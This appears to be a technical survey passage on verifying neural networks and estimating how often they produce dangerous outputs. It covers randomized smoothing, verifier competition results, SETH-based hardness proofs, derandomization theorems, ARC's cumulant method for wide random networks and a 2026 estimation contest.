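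Even these networks can take a lot of computation to verify fully. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the CIFAR-10 networks from one training method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and didn't change which networks offered the best trade-offs.

This kind of certificate covers only inputs close to a particular input, so the hospital would need a new certificate for each form. If interval bounds were enough, the overhead would be about 200%.

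### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size or architecture. It replaces the network with a smoothed version that returns the answer the original gives most often when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input.

If the network answers "safe" for a fraction p of the noisy copies of an input, where p is more than 1/2, the smoothed version answers "safe" for every input within a straight-line distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.977, it is about 2, so the distance is about 2σ.

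Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the network's answer changes at a flat boundary perpendicular to this movement. The share of copies with the original answer then falls to one half when d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p), so no smaller movement can change the majority answer.

We usually can't compute p exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a certificate typically takes about 100,000 forward passes and has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 at this confidence level, and the certified distance is about 3.8σ. With 100 copies it would be about 1.5σ, and certifying 5σ would take about 24 million. A larger σ also increases the certified distance, but the extra noise makes the network less accurate.

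The certified distance is the same in every direction. *Position* (2025) contrasts this with interval bounds and convex relaxations, which can account for a network being more sensitive to some changes than to others.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed version, so the hospital would also have to use that version for its patients, which takes many forward passes per form. Changing one yes/no answer moves the input by a distance of 1, so even if all 100,000 copies received the same prediction, σ would have to be at least 0.26 for the certificate to cover that change.

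### What complete verifiers can handle

The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe gives a good picture of what verifiers can do in practice. In 2026, its main track had 3,373 questions, most of them about whether small changes to an input could alter a network's answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them on a single graphics card, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

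| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
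| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

Some of the aircraft questions took days when researchers first tried them, and a few never finished. Four verifiers also settled all 100 questions about networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. So worst-case hardness doesn't stop verifiers from solving modest examples of the kind used in the hardness proofs.

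The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of the verification questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. The benchmarks for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers also exclude questions that simple linear bounds could answer, which makes scores on them look worse.

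SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, combines an attack with linear bounds and does no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Counterexamples are thus often easy to find, but most of the proofs in this competition required more than a single set of bounds.

The competition can't fully check claims that a network is safe. The organisers test a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, but the designers had already removed the cases in which an attack succeeded, so a faulty verifier could get the same score. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a proof may fail when the output is very close to the limit.

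None of the networks in the table is a language model. The input to the sentence classifiers is 30 numbers that a separate language model computed from the text, and the proofs don't cover that model. The vision transformers, with two or three layers of attention, are the closest to a language model in architecture, but a language model with 70 billion parameters is about 900,000 times larger than they are and about 500 times larger than VGG16. A regulator would also want guarantees for every prompt, rather than for small changes to one prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

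## Estimating average behaviour in the worst case

The hospital's insurer only needs to know how often forms from real patients lead to a dangerous dose, not whether any possible form does. Anyone who can run the network can estimate this frequency without looking at the weights. It is much less clear whether access to the weights reduces the computation needed for the estimate.

An estimation problem consists of a network f, a distribution over its inputs and an acceptable error. The task is to approximate the average of f(x) over that distribution to within that error. If f outputs 1 for a dangerous dose and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a dangerous dose. If x is drawn uniformly from the box where every coordinate is between 0 and 1, the average is the integral of f over that box.

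### The sampling benchmark

Monte Carlo sampling draws N random inputs, runs the network on each and averages the outputs. Let σ² be the variance of the output, meaning its average squared distance from the true mean. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of N outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. To get an average squared error of ε²σ², we therefore need 1/ε² forward passes.

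If a dangerous dose has probability p, then σ² is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With 10,000 forward passes, the typical error is at most half a percentage point. This bound doesn't depend on the number of questions on the form or the number of weights. One more decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many passes. For a language model, one sample may be a whole answer, which takes a forward pass for every token.

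An error of half a percentage point is too large to be useful if the true probability p is one in a million. The typical error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(pN), so measuring such a probability to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. With far fewer than a million runs, the hospital would usually see no dangerous dose. If it sees none in N runs, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N, because if p were 3/N, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 3/N)^N, or about 5%.

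After a million clean runs, p could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 dangerous doses if the hospital then used the network a billion times. To show that it should expect less than one dangerous dose in total, the hospital would have to test the network on three times as many forms as the network will ever process in use. This is an overhead of 300%, and the result holds only if the test forms resemble those of future patients.

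### A limit for algorithms that read the weights

Sampling runs the network without reading its weights. Feischl and colleagues cite proofs by Philipp Grohs and co-authors that no method that only runs the network on chosen inputs can converge faster than sampling for all networks, and then ask whether an algorithm that also reads the weights could do better.

Let N now be the total number of steps, including those that read the weights, and let ‖f‖ be the root mean square of the network's output. An algorithm has error exponent γ on a class of networks if there is a constant C such that, for every network in the class, the algorithm's error after N steps is at most C‖f‖N^(−γ) + C²N^(−2γ). The second term matters only when ‖f‖ is very small. Sampling achieves every exponent below 1/2. Feischl and colleagues proved that, under SETH, no algorithm has an exponent above 1/2 on the class of networks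 with three hidden layers.

The theorem holds even when the number of inputs, the width and the number of nonzero weights per layer are all at most proportional to log N, the weights come from a fixed finite list, and the output always lies between 0 and 1. Sparse connections, low-precision weights and bounded outputs are therefore not enough to make averaging easy.

### The proof

The proof turns a formula into a network whose average output is exactly zero if the formula is unsatisfiable, and slightly above zero otherwise. Its main component is a ramp, which outputs 0 up to 0.5, rises steeply, and stays at 1 from some point on. For example, 5·max(0, 2t − 1) − 5·max(0, 2t − 1.2) reaches 1 at t = 0.6. Each of the three hidden layers computes one round of ramps:

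1. The first layer applies a ramp to every term in the formula, again using the value 1 − x for "not x".
2. The second layer adds up the results within each clause and applies a ramp to each sum.
3. The third layer adds up the results for all m clauses, subtracts m − 1 and applies one more ramp.

For the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁), the terms x₂ and "not x₁" both have the value 0.7 at the input (0.3, 0.7), which the ramp turns into 1. Both clauses then give 1, so the output is the ramp of 1 + 1 − 1, which is 1. At (0.3, 0.3), the first clause gives 0, so the output is the ramp of 0 + 1 − 1, which is 0.

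Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable, and take any point in the box. If we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, some clause is false. Before rounding, every term in that clause is at most 0.5, so the ramps turn them all into 0 and the clause contributes 0. The last ramp therefore receives at most (m − 1) − (m − 1) = 0. The output is 0 at every point in the box, so the average is also 0.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 1 wherever every input is within 0.4 of that assignment. This region has volume 0.4ⁿ for n variables. A steeper ramp can raise 0.4 to 1/(2 + δ) for any small δ > 0, so the average output is at least (2 + δ)^(−n). With δ = 0.01 and n = 100, this bound is about 5 × 10⁻³¹.

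Sampling fails on these networks because the region it must hit is so small that reaching it takes about 2.01ⁿ runs, slightly more than trying every assignment. Suppose instead that an algorithm had error at most about ‖f‖·N^(−0.6) after N steps. Let I be the true average. Since the output lies between 0 and 1, ‖f‖ is at most √I, so the error falls below I once N exceeds roughly I^(−1/1.2). For a satisfiable formula, I is at least 2.01^(−n), so roughly 2^(0.84n) steps are enough to tell the average from zero. The same algorithm would work for clauses of any fixed length, which would contradict SETH.

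Sampling matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. Feischl and colleagues describe a version that draws inputs with a finite number of binary digits and computes every output exactly. The hard networks are small enough that a forward pass takes only a power of log N steps, so N steps are enough for almost N samples. With probability at least 2/3, the error is at most C‖f‖/√N times a power of log N, plus C/N. The lower bound also covers randomized algorithms like this one if we assume SETH for them.

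### Fewer inputs and fewer layers

Reducing the number of inputs doesn't help if the network can be deep. Feischl and colleagues add layers that turn a single input into n numbers, which can be brought close to any combination of 0s and 1s by choosing the input. The same limit therefore holds for networks with one input and a depth proportional to log N.

Averaging over only some of the inputs is hard too. Suppose the insurer wants a separate average for each of the D = 2⁵⁰ ways of answering the first 50 questions, taken over all the ways of answering the other 50. Running the network on every form takes D² forward passes. Under SETH, no algorithm can compute these averages with relative error below about 1/(2√D) in D^(2−ξ) steps, for any fixed ξ > 0, as D grows.

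With two hidden layers, the network can still have an average of zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. But for a satisfiable formula with k terms per clause, the proof guarantees an average only a little below (1/(2k))ⁿ. This guarantee gets weaker as clauses get longer, and SETH concerns long clauses, so the proof doesn't give the exponent 1/2.

The average output of a network with one hidden layer is easy to compute because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so an algorithm can treat each hidden unit separately. A unit that computes max(0, a·x − b) depends on the inputs only through a·x. If the inputs are uniform over a ball, a closed formula gives the unit's average. If they are uniform over a d-dimensional box, Feischl and colleagues reduce the average to a one-dimensional integral, and evaluating the integrand at one point takes on the order of d operations. The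 accuracy depends on the weights and gets worse if one of them is very close to zero but not exactly zero. This method doesn't apply to units in a second hidden layer, because they receive a nonlinear function of the inputs.

A network's average can therefore be easy to find even when its maximum is hard to find. Soltanalian's networks with four hidden units per clause have one hidden layer, and finding their maximum on the box is NP-hard. But each hidden unit depends on at most three inputs. If the inputs are uniform and every clause has three different variables, each clause adds exactly 5/72 to the average, so the network for a formula with m clauses has an average of 5m/72 whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

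### The limit without SETH

Since SETH is false, the theorem needs a new assumption. The three-layer construction works for clauses of any length, so the CNF-SAT hypothesis can replace SETH if the algorithm's time limit is N times a polynomial in the network's size. The best possible exponent is then still 1/2. With the same construction, the Satisfiability Hypothesis only rules out errors as small as 2^(−(log N)^(1+c)) for any c > 0, which doesn't rule out even an exponent of 100.

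Quasi-Monte Carlo methods are one candidate for a better exponent. They replace random inputs with points spread more evenly over the box, and their error can fall almost as fast as 1/N if the function is smooth enough. Feischl and colleagues tried these methods on functions that resemble the hard networks, with bumps at a randomly chosen half of the box's corners, and found that the methods didn't work reliably. The researchers cite a proof that quasi-Monte Carlo does better than random sampling on certain networks with random weights, and they suspect that typical trained networks are easier than their hard examples.

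### Moderate accuracy

The theorem concerns errors far smaller than anyone needs. Its networks have size proportional to log N, so N is exponential in the network's size and the error is exponentially small. An error of one percentage point would probably be small enough for the insurer.

The exponent also doesn't reflect factors polynomial in the network's size, because for such small networks these factors are only powers of log N. For a network with S weights, sampling takes about S/ε² steps, and the theorem doesn't rule out a method that takes S + 1/ε² steps. For a model with 70 billion weights and ε = 0.01, such a method would reduce the computation from 10,000 forward passes to about one.

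In general, we can't hope to estimate a network's average output with much less computation than one forward pass. If a network ignores its inputs, its average is its output on any one of them, and no general method finds that much faster than a forward pass. So for moderate accuracy, the question is how much computation the best method needs, between one forward pass and 1/ε² passes.

Estimating the average probably takes close to 1/ε² runs' worth of computation in the worst case, though the argument for this is informal. A ReLU network can imitate any logic circuit, including one that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Suppose a network has 17 yes/no inputs, giving 131,072 possible combinations, and outputs one bit of the hash of those inputs. The average output should be about 50%, give or take 0.14 percentage points. An algorithm that can learn about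 a hash only by computing it must compute about 62,000 of them to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.1 points. Sampling takes 250,000 runs, only about four times as many. A much faster method would have to process many hashes together, which good hash functions probably don't allow.

We can infer little from this argument about networks that don't contain a hash function. Feischl and colleagues leave open whether some useful class of networks allows a better exponent. One attempt to reduce computation is to estimate the average from the weights, in networks whose weights are random.

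### Replacing random samples with a fixed procedure

A random sample can be unrepresentative, and two auditors who draw different samples may disagree. A deterministic algorithm would always give the same answer. The simplest runs every network on the same public list of test inputs, but this fails if the list is short. Let dᵢ(x) be the number of answers in form x that differ from those in the i-th listed form. For yes/no answers, dᵢ(x) is a linear function of x, so a single hidden unit can compute max(0, 1 − dᵢ(x)), which is 1 on the i-th listed form and 0 on every other form. A network that outputs 24 minus 20 times the sum of these units gives a dose of 4 milligrams on every listed form and 24 on all others. The list must therefore have more entries than the network could have hidden units.

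If it is long enough, a single list of inputs can work for every network of a given size. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a network's description has n bits, so there are at most 2ⁿ networks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random list of K inputs gives an error above ε for any one network with probability at most 2e^(−2Kε²). If K is more than about 0.35n/ε², these probabilities add up to less than 1 over all the networks, so at least one list gives an error of at most ε for every network.

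For a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each and an error of one percentage point, this list has about 55 million inputs. By the same inequality, a fresh random sample needs about 18,000 inputs for 95% confidence. The argument also doesn't provide a way to construct the list or recognise a good one.

Chen and Tell (2020), in *Simple and fast derandomization from very hard functions*, studied the general form of this problem, which is how much longer a deterministic algorithm takes than a random one. Suppose a random algorithm answers a yes/no question about an input of n bits in T steps. They proved that a deterministic algorithm can do so in n·T^(1+c) steps, for any fixed c > 0, under two assumptions:

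- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-size circuit can invert, except with a negligible chance of success.
- For a small enough δ and a large enough k, some problem on m-bit inputs can be solved in 2^(km) steps, but not in 2^((k−δ)m) steps even with 2^((1−δ)m) bits of advice. Here advice means extra information that depends only on m. The problem must be this hard for all but finitely many values of m.

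The new satisfiability algorithms contradict neither assumption.

Chen and Tell don't discuss neural networks, so applying their theorem to estimation is an interpretation. Suppose the question is whether dangerous doses occur more than 2% or less than 1% of the time. Then n is the length of the network's description, and T is the time that sampling takes, about 1/ε² forward passes. Ignoring the small exponent c, the deterministic algorithm takes on the order of n/ε² forward passes, about as many as the fixed list. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, n is about 10¹², so the algorithm would take roughly a trillion times as long as sampling.

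### Where the factor of n comes from

The deterministic algorithm uses a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short string, the seed, into a long string that the randomized algorithm can use in place of random bits. It runs the randomized algorithm once for every seed and takes the majority answer, so its running time depends mainly on the number of seeds.

Earlier constructions tried to fool every circuit of size T. This takes at least about T seeds, so the total is at least T² steps. Chen and Tell noticed that about n seeds could be enough, because the random algorithm is a fixed program and only its n-bit input can vary. Their generator first uses a table of the hard problem's answers to turn each seed into a small power of n pseudorandom bits, then uses a one-way function to stretch these to the full length very quickly.

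The total can be lowered to n^(1+c)·T steps for every running time T that grows more slowly than 2^(n^a) for all a > 0, under two assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions that resist circuits of size 2^(m^b) for some b > 0, although ordinary one-way functions are enough if T is a polynomial. The second is that some problem can be solved in 2^(δm)·T′(m) steps but not in T′(m) steps with 2^((1−δ)m) bits of advice, where T′(m) is 2^(O(δm))·T(2^((1−δ)m)).

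Under #NSETH, the factor of n is unavoidable. Chen and Tell proved that for every k ≥ 1 and c > 0, some problems that take a random algorithm n^k steps can't be solved deterministically in n^(k+1−c) steps. The idea is easiest to see for k = 1, with two lists of n vectors and the task of counting orthogonal pairs:

1. A prover sends a polynomial with roughly n coefficients. It claims that the value at j is the number of vectors in the first list that are orthogonal to the j-th vector in the second.
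2. A random verifier compares this polynomial with the correct one at a single random point, which takes about n steps. Two different polynomials of this size agree at very few points, so a false claim almost always fails.
3. The verifier adds up the values at 1, 2, …, n to get the total number of orthogonal pairs.

If a deterministic algorithm could do the second step in n^1.9 time, the polynomial could be used as a hint to certify the exact count in well under n² time. Splitting a formula's variables into two halves would then make it possible to certify its number of satisfying assignments faster than #NSETH allows.

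Since #NSETH is false, the proof no longer shows that the factor of n is necessary. The proof would still work if we instead assumed directly that certifying the count for k + 1 lists of n vectors takes nearly n^(k+1) steps. The new algorithms aren't known to refute this assumption.

We can prove without any hypothesis that a deterministic algorithm sometimes needs at least n steps in total. For example, a random algorithm can estimate the share of 1s in a list of n bits by reading a few hundred of them, while a deterministic one has to read a constant fraction of the list. But this argument doesn't rule out a deterministic algorithm that takes n + T steps. For a network, T already includes at least one forward pass, which takes about as many steps as reading the weights, so adding n would hardly matter.

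### Errors that are hard to find

The factor of n mostly disappears if the deterministic algorithm is allowed to be wrong on inputs that are too hard to find. For polynomial T = n^k, Chen and Tell obtained an algorithm that runs in n^c·T steps, with a negligible chance of error on inputs from any source that takes at most T steps to produce one. They assumed that one-way functions exist and that there is a hard problem like the one in the n^(1+c)·T result, but with T′(m) = 2^((1−δ)(2k/c)m + O(δm)) and twice as many bits of advice.

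Ball, Chen and Tell (2025), in *Towards Free Lunch Derandomization from Necessary Assumptions (and OWFs)*, aimed for a stronger guarantee. A "free lunch" result gives a simulation of a random algorithm that takes about T steps, and any polynomial-time algorithm's probability of finding an input on which the simulation errs shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. The only earlier result of this kind assumed a function whose output bits are hard to compute together much faster than one at a time, much like the hash function in the earlier example.

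The 2025 results use more standard assumptions. Each result requires one-way functions and a function f that is hard on every distribution that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample. In the table, T is a polynomial and c is a small constant. The results in the first two rows require a suitable f for every polynomial T.

| What f must satisfy | Deterministic running time |
|---|---|
| Highly regular circuits of size T^(1+c) and depth n^o(1) compute f, but random algorithms can't in time T^(1−c) | T^(2+O(c)), or T^(1+O(c)) with about log n bits of advice |
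| An algorithm computes f in time T, but random algorithms can't if limited to memory T^(1−c) and time T^(1+c) | The same |
| An algorithm computes f(x), a string of k = n^c bits, in time T^(1+O(c)), but random algorithms can't reconstruct 99% of it in time T^(1+c) after looking up only k^0.01 of the bits | T^(1+O(c)), with no advice |

The advice in the first two rows depends only on the input's length, so it doesn't explain any particular network. Ball and colleagues can remove it by replacing one-way functions with a more general assumption. They assume that a generator running in time n^(1+c) can stretch ℓ^c bits to ℓ bits that look random to every algorithm running in time proportional to n, even when ℓ is much smaller than n. They also proved that any free lunch result requires some hardness over all these distributions.

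These methods make the pseudorandom bits depend on the input, through f. For a network, this means the test inputs depend on the weights. Memorising a public list then stops working, because every change to the weights also changes the list.

Training is an efficient random procedure, so if we read the theorems as statements about networks, a training run would have a negligible chance of producing a network for which the estimate is wrong, even if an attacker designed the run to cause such an error. Assuming only that one-way functions exist gives a weaker guarantee, that errors are rare among uniformly random inputs to the estimator. This guarantee is much less useful here because the description of a trained network does not resemble a random string of bits.

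These guarantees are all asymptotic, and nobody has worked out how large a network must be before they are meaningful. The deterministic methods also take at least about as much computation as the sampling they replace, so an estimate with a 1% error takes the equivalent of on the order of 10,000 forward passes.

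## Estimating the average output of random networks without sampling

For a wide network with random weights, an algorithm can estimate the average output from the weights with much less computation than sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) proved this for networks of fixed depth and tested it on small networks.

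The networks have L hidden layers, n units in every layer, and no bias terms. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the values about the same size from layer to layer. The n inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over these inputs. The randomness of the weights matters only for scoring, since the guarantee concerns the squared error averaged over many such networks. Most theory about random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. That average is zero for every output, so it would be useless here.

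### Cumulants

The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any inputs. A full description of the joint distribution of n numbers would be far too large, so the algorithm keeps only some of its cumulants.

The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a single quantity X with mean μ and variance σ², the third cumulant is the average of (X − μ)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth is the average of (X − μ)⁴ minus 3σ⁴. The average of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. For example, the average of XY is the product of the two means plus the joint cumulant of X and Y, which is therefore their covariance.

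Each unit in a wide layer receives a sum of n values with random weights, which is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so those of the values entering a wide layer are small. The square of an order-r cumulant of these values is typically about n^(1−r), or n^(2−r) if every unit in the cumulant appears an even number of times. Third-order cumulants are therefore about 1/n, and dropping them causes a squared error of about 1/n².

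### One layer by hand

Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, z), where z = 2h₁ − h₂. We can estimate the average of max(0, z) using only means and variances:

1. The average of max(0, x₁) is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The average of its square is 0.5, because the ReLU removes half of a symmetric distribution. The variance of h₁ is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341, and h₂ has the same mean and variance.
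2. The mean of z is μ = 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399. Its variance is 4 × 0.341 + 0.341 = 1.704, so its standard deviation σ is 1.305.
3. If z were Gaussian, the average of max(0, z) would be μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. This gives 0.744.

The true average is 0.646, so the estimate is 15% too high. Steps 1 and 2 are exact, so the whole error comes from treating z as Gaussian when it is a sum of only two terms. In a layer with hundreds of units, the same step would usually be much more accurate. In this example, the leading correction for the third cumulant of z lowers the estimate to 0.718, and the one for the fourth lowers it further, to 0.688.

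### Covariances and repeated units

Passing cumulants through a weight matrix W is simple. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ, the outputs have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. An order-k cumulant has k indices, and the algorithm multiplies by W once for each, which takes on the order of n^(k+1) operations.

The ReLU is harder because it isn't linear. Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials suited to a bell curve. For a curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the first four polynomials are 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. Every polynomial after the first averages to zero over the curve, and so does the product of any two different ones. The ReLU's expansion begins 0.399 + 0.5t + 0.199(t² − 1).

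If two units receive Gaussian values with variance 1 and correlation ρ, this expansion gives the covariance of their outputs as

0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

At width 256, a typical correlation between two units is about 1/√256, or 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second 0.0003, so the first term alone is within about 2% of the correct value, and closer at greater widths.

But a unit's correlation with itself is 1 at any width. The sum is then the variance, 0.341, while the first term alone gives 0.25. If the algorithm kept only the first term, it would underestimate the variance of every unit in every layer, and widening the network wouldn't reduce the error. The same problem affects every higher-order cumulant in which a unit appears more than once.

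Power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of different units' outputs, such as the covariance of h₁² and h₂, solve this problem. The algorithm takes separate Hermite expansions of the ReLU's square, cube and so on, which already contain the contributions that don't shrink with width. It then recovers the ordinary cumulants from the power cumulants. For example, the third-order cumulant of h₁, h₁ and h₂ is the covariance of h₁² and h₂, minus twice the mean of h₁ times the covariance of h₁ and h₂. For variances, this means subtracting the square of the mean from the average squared output, as in step 1 above.

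Dropping cumulants just above the cutoff can also cause errors. If the algorithm tracks only means, it drops the variances, which don't shrink with width. If it stops at the third order, it drops fourth-order cumulants in which two units each appear twice, and these are larger than the others. So when the highest order is odd, Wu and colleagues also keep the sum of all such terms of the next order, as one number per layer. If the algorithm tracks only means, this number is the total variance. When they removed both this number and the power cumulants, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

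### What the theorem guarantees

If the algorithm keeps cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error is on the order of n^(−K) for a fixed number of layers. The table shows how the leading term of the operation count grows for ReLU networks.

| Highest order K | Mean squared error | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 4n²L | same |
| 2 | 1/n² | 7n³L | same |
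| 3 | 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

A forward pass takes about 2n²L operations, so the operation count in the first row is equivalent to about two passes. The count in the second row is equivalent to about 3.5n passes, or roughly 900 at width 256.

The factorised version saves a factor of about n by never writing out the n³ third-order cumulants. *Everything we tried*, an account of using the method by the contestant 504aldo, explains how. Each ReLU layer adds some non-Gaussianity, and the algorithm stores this contribution as a few n × n matrices whose products give the cumulants. Later layers transform these matrices rather than the full table of cumulants. The estimate doesn't change, but the number of contributions grows with every layer, so the operation count contains L². Going by the leading terms, the factorised version needs fewer operations at third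 order if the width is more than about 13 times the number of hidden layers.

Wu and colleagues proved two bounds on the time needed to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Both assume a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions in place of the ReLU, and an ε that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

- The basic version takes on the order of n²/ε² steps.
- If ε² is at most on the order of 1/n², the factorised version takes on the order of n/ε² steps.

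Sampling uses 1/ε² forward passes, which take on the order of n²/ε² steps in total. The basic version takes about as many steps as sampling, and the factorised version is faster by a factor of n.

To reach a given ε, the algorithm chooses the smallest K for which n^(−K) is at most ε². Then n^(K−1) is less than 1/ε², so the basic version takes n^(K+1) steps, which is fewer than n²/ε². The bound is loosest when ε² is an exact power of 1/n. For example, if ε² = 1/n³, sampling takes about n³ forward passes and the factorised version takes about n, apart from constant factors.

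These theorems don't depend on SETH or any other unproven hypothesis. They also don't conflict with the limit on error exponents for worst-case networks, both because they concern random networks and because the time n/ε² still grows like 1/ε² as the error ε shrinks, as it does for sampling. The method reduces the factor multiplying 1/ε².

Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to the ReLU, which isn't a polynomial. With polynomial activations and fixed depth, the network's output is a polynomial of fixed degree in the inputs, so we could compute its average exactly in polynomial time by expanding it. But the exponent would be enormous. A network with ten quadratic layers has degree 1,024, so its expansion would have about n^1024 terms for large n.

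### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They got reference values by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, the factorised version needed about 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling to reach the same error with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times fewer with four hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

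The method is exact for networks with one hidden layer. It is inaccurate for narrow networks, where adding higher-order terms can make the estimate worse, as expected of a series that is accurate only when the width n is large.

The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L layers of width n, the squared error at order K is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends on K, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the number of layers would therefore multiply the error by about 8 at third order and 16 at fourth, whereas sampling doesn't get less accurate with depth. They don't know whether any method that avoids sampling can match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error shrinks.

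The advantage is also smaller in seconds than in operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the code often takes longer than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. Slow Python code takes up most of the running time but performs only a small fraction of the operations. The published operation counts also leave out redundant work that the program currently does, such as computing the covariance of units 1 and 2 and again of units 2 and 1. On networks with two hidden layers, the method was still faster than sampling.

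### Rare events

The method can also estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in a sample, which may matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the unit's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They used third-order cumulants and compared the result with sampling that took a similar number of operations, enough for N = 5,695 forward passes.

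For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about two in a million, the cumulant method's relative error was below 30%. Sampling would need about six million passes to do as well, over 1,000 times the 5,695 allowed. With only 5,695 passes, sampling does worse than always estimating zero, because the sample usually contains no events, and when it does contain one, the estimate is far too high. The cumulant method remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than estimating zero.

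One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the unit's value from samples, then calculated the probability by assuming a normal distribution. A second also estimated the third cumulant from samples, and did better than the first but worse than the method that computes cumulants from the weights. So that method's advantage over the first alternative comes both from using the third cumulant and from computing it more accurately.

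These events are still a favourable case, because the unit's value is nearly Gaussian and the event is that it lands far out in the tail. But a dangerous output that depends on one exact combination of inputs might barely affect the low-order cumulants.

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. At each step they used means and covariances to estimate the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs, then adjusted the smaller network to reduce it. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on 36 random inputs per step, which took a comparable number of operations. One possible reason is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while the cumulant method's errors can stay in the same direction. The small network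 also stops being random once training begins.

### A public contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these results by any method, including sampling. Contestants receive a random ReLU network's weights and estimate the average of each unit in the last hidden layer. AIcrowd scores an entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used. Entries that use less than a set minimum share are scored as if they had used that minimum.

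AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256, the number of hidden layers at 32, and the budget at the equivalent of about 65,000 forward passes. Sampling won this round. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, the gain from ARC's third-order method was a factor of 46 with 4 layers but 1.3 with 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

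Many of the best published entries used a very regular set of inputs. The networks have no added constants, so doubling the input doubles the output. Contestants could therefore handle the input's length exactly and choose only its direction. Several teams independently chose the same 66,048 directions, spread almost perfectly evenly. In an updated version of the survey, jamesrahenry (2026) reports a proof by the contestant Kellen Heraty that this set is nearly optimal. For infinitely wide random networks with 32 layers, no other fixed set of the same size with nonnegative weights can reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%. A much better method would have to adapt to the particular network or use negative weights.

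The most successful attempt to improve the cumulant method in that round came from a team called Puffi, which replaced the fourth-order cumulants with a compressed version that had at most four components per layer. This reduced the error by 77% compared with third-order cumulants alone, but the error was still about eight times that of the method using evenly spread directions.

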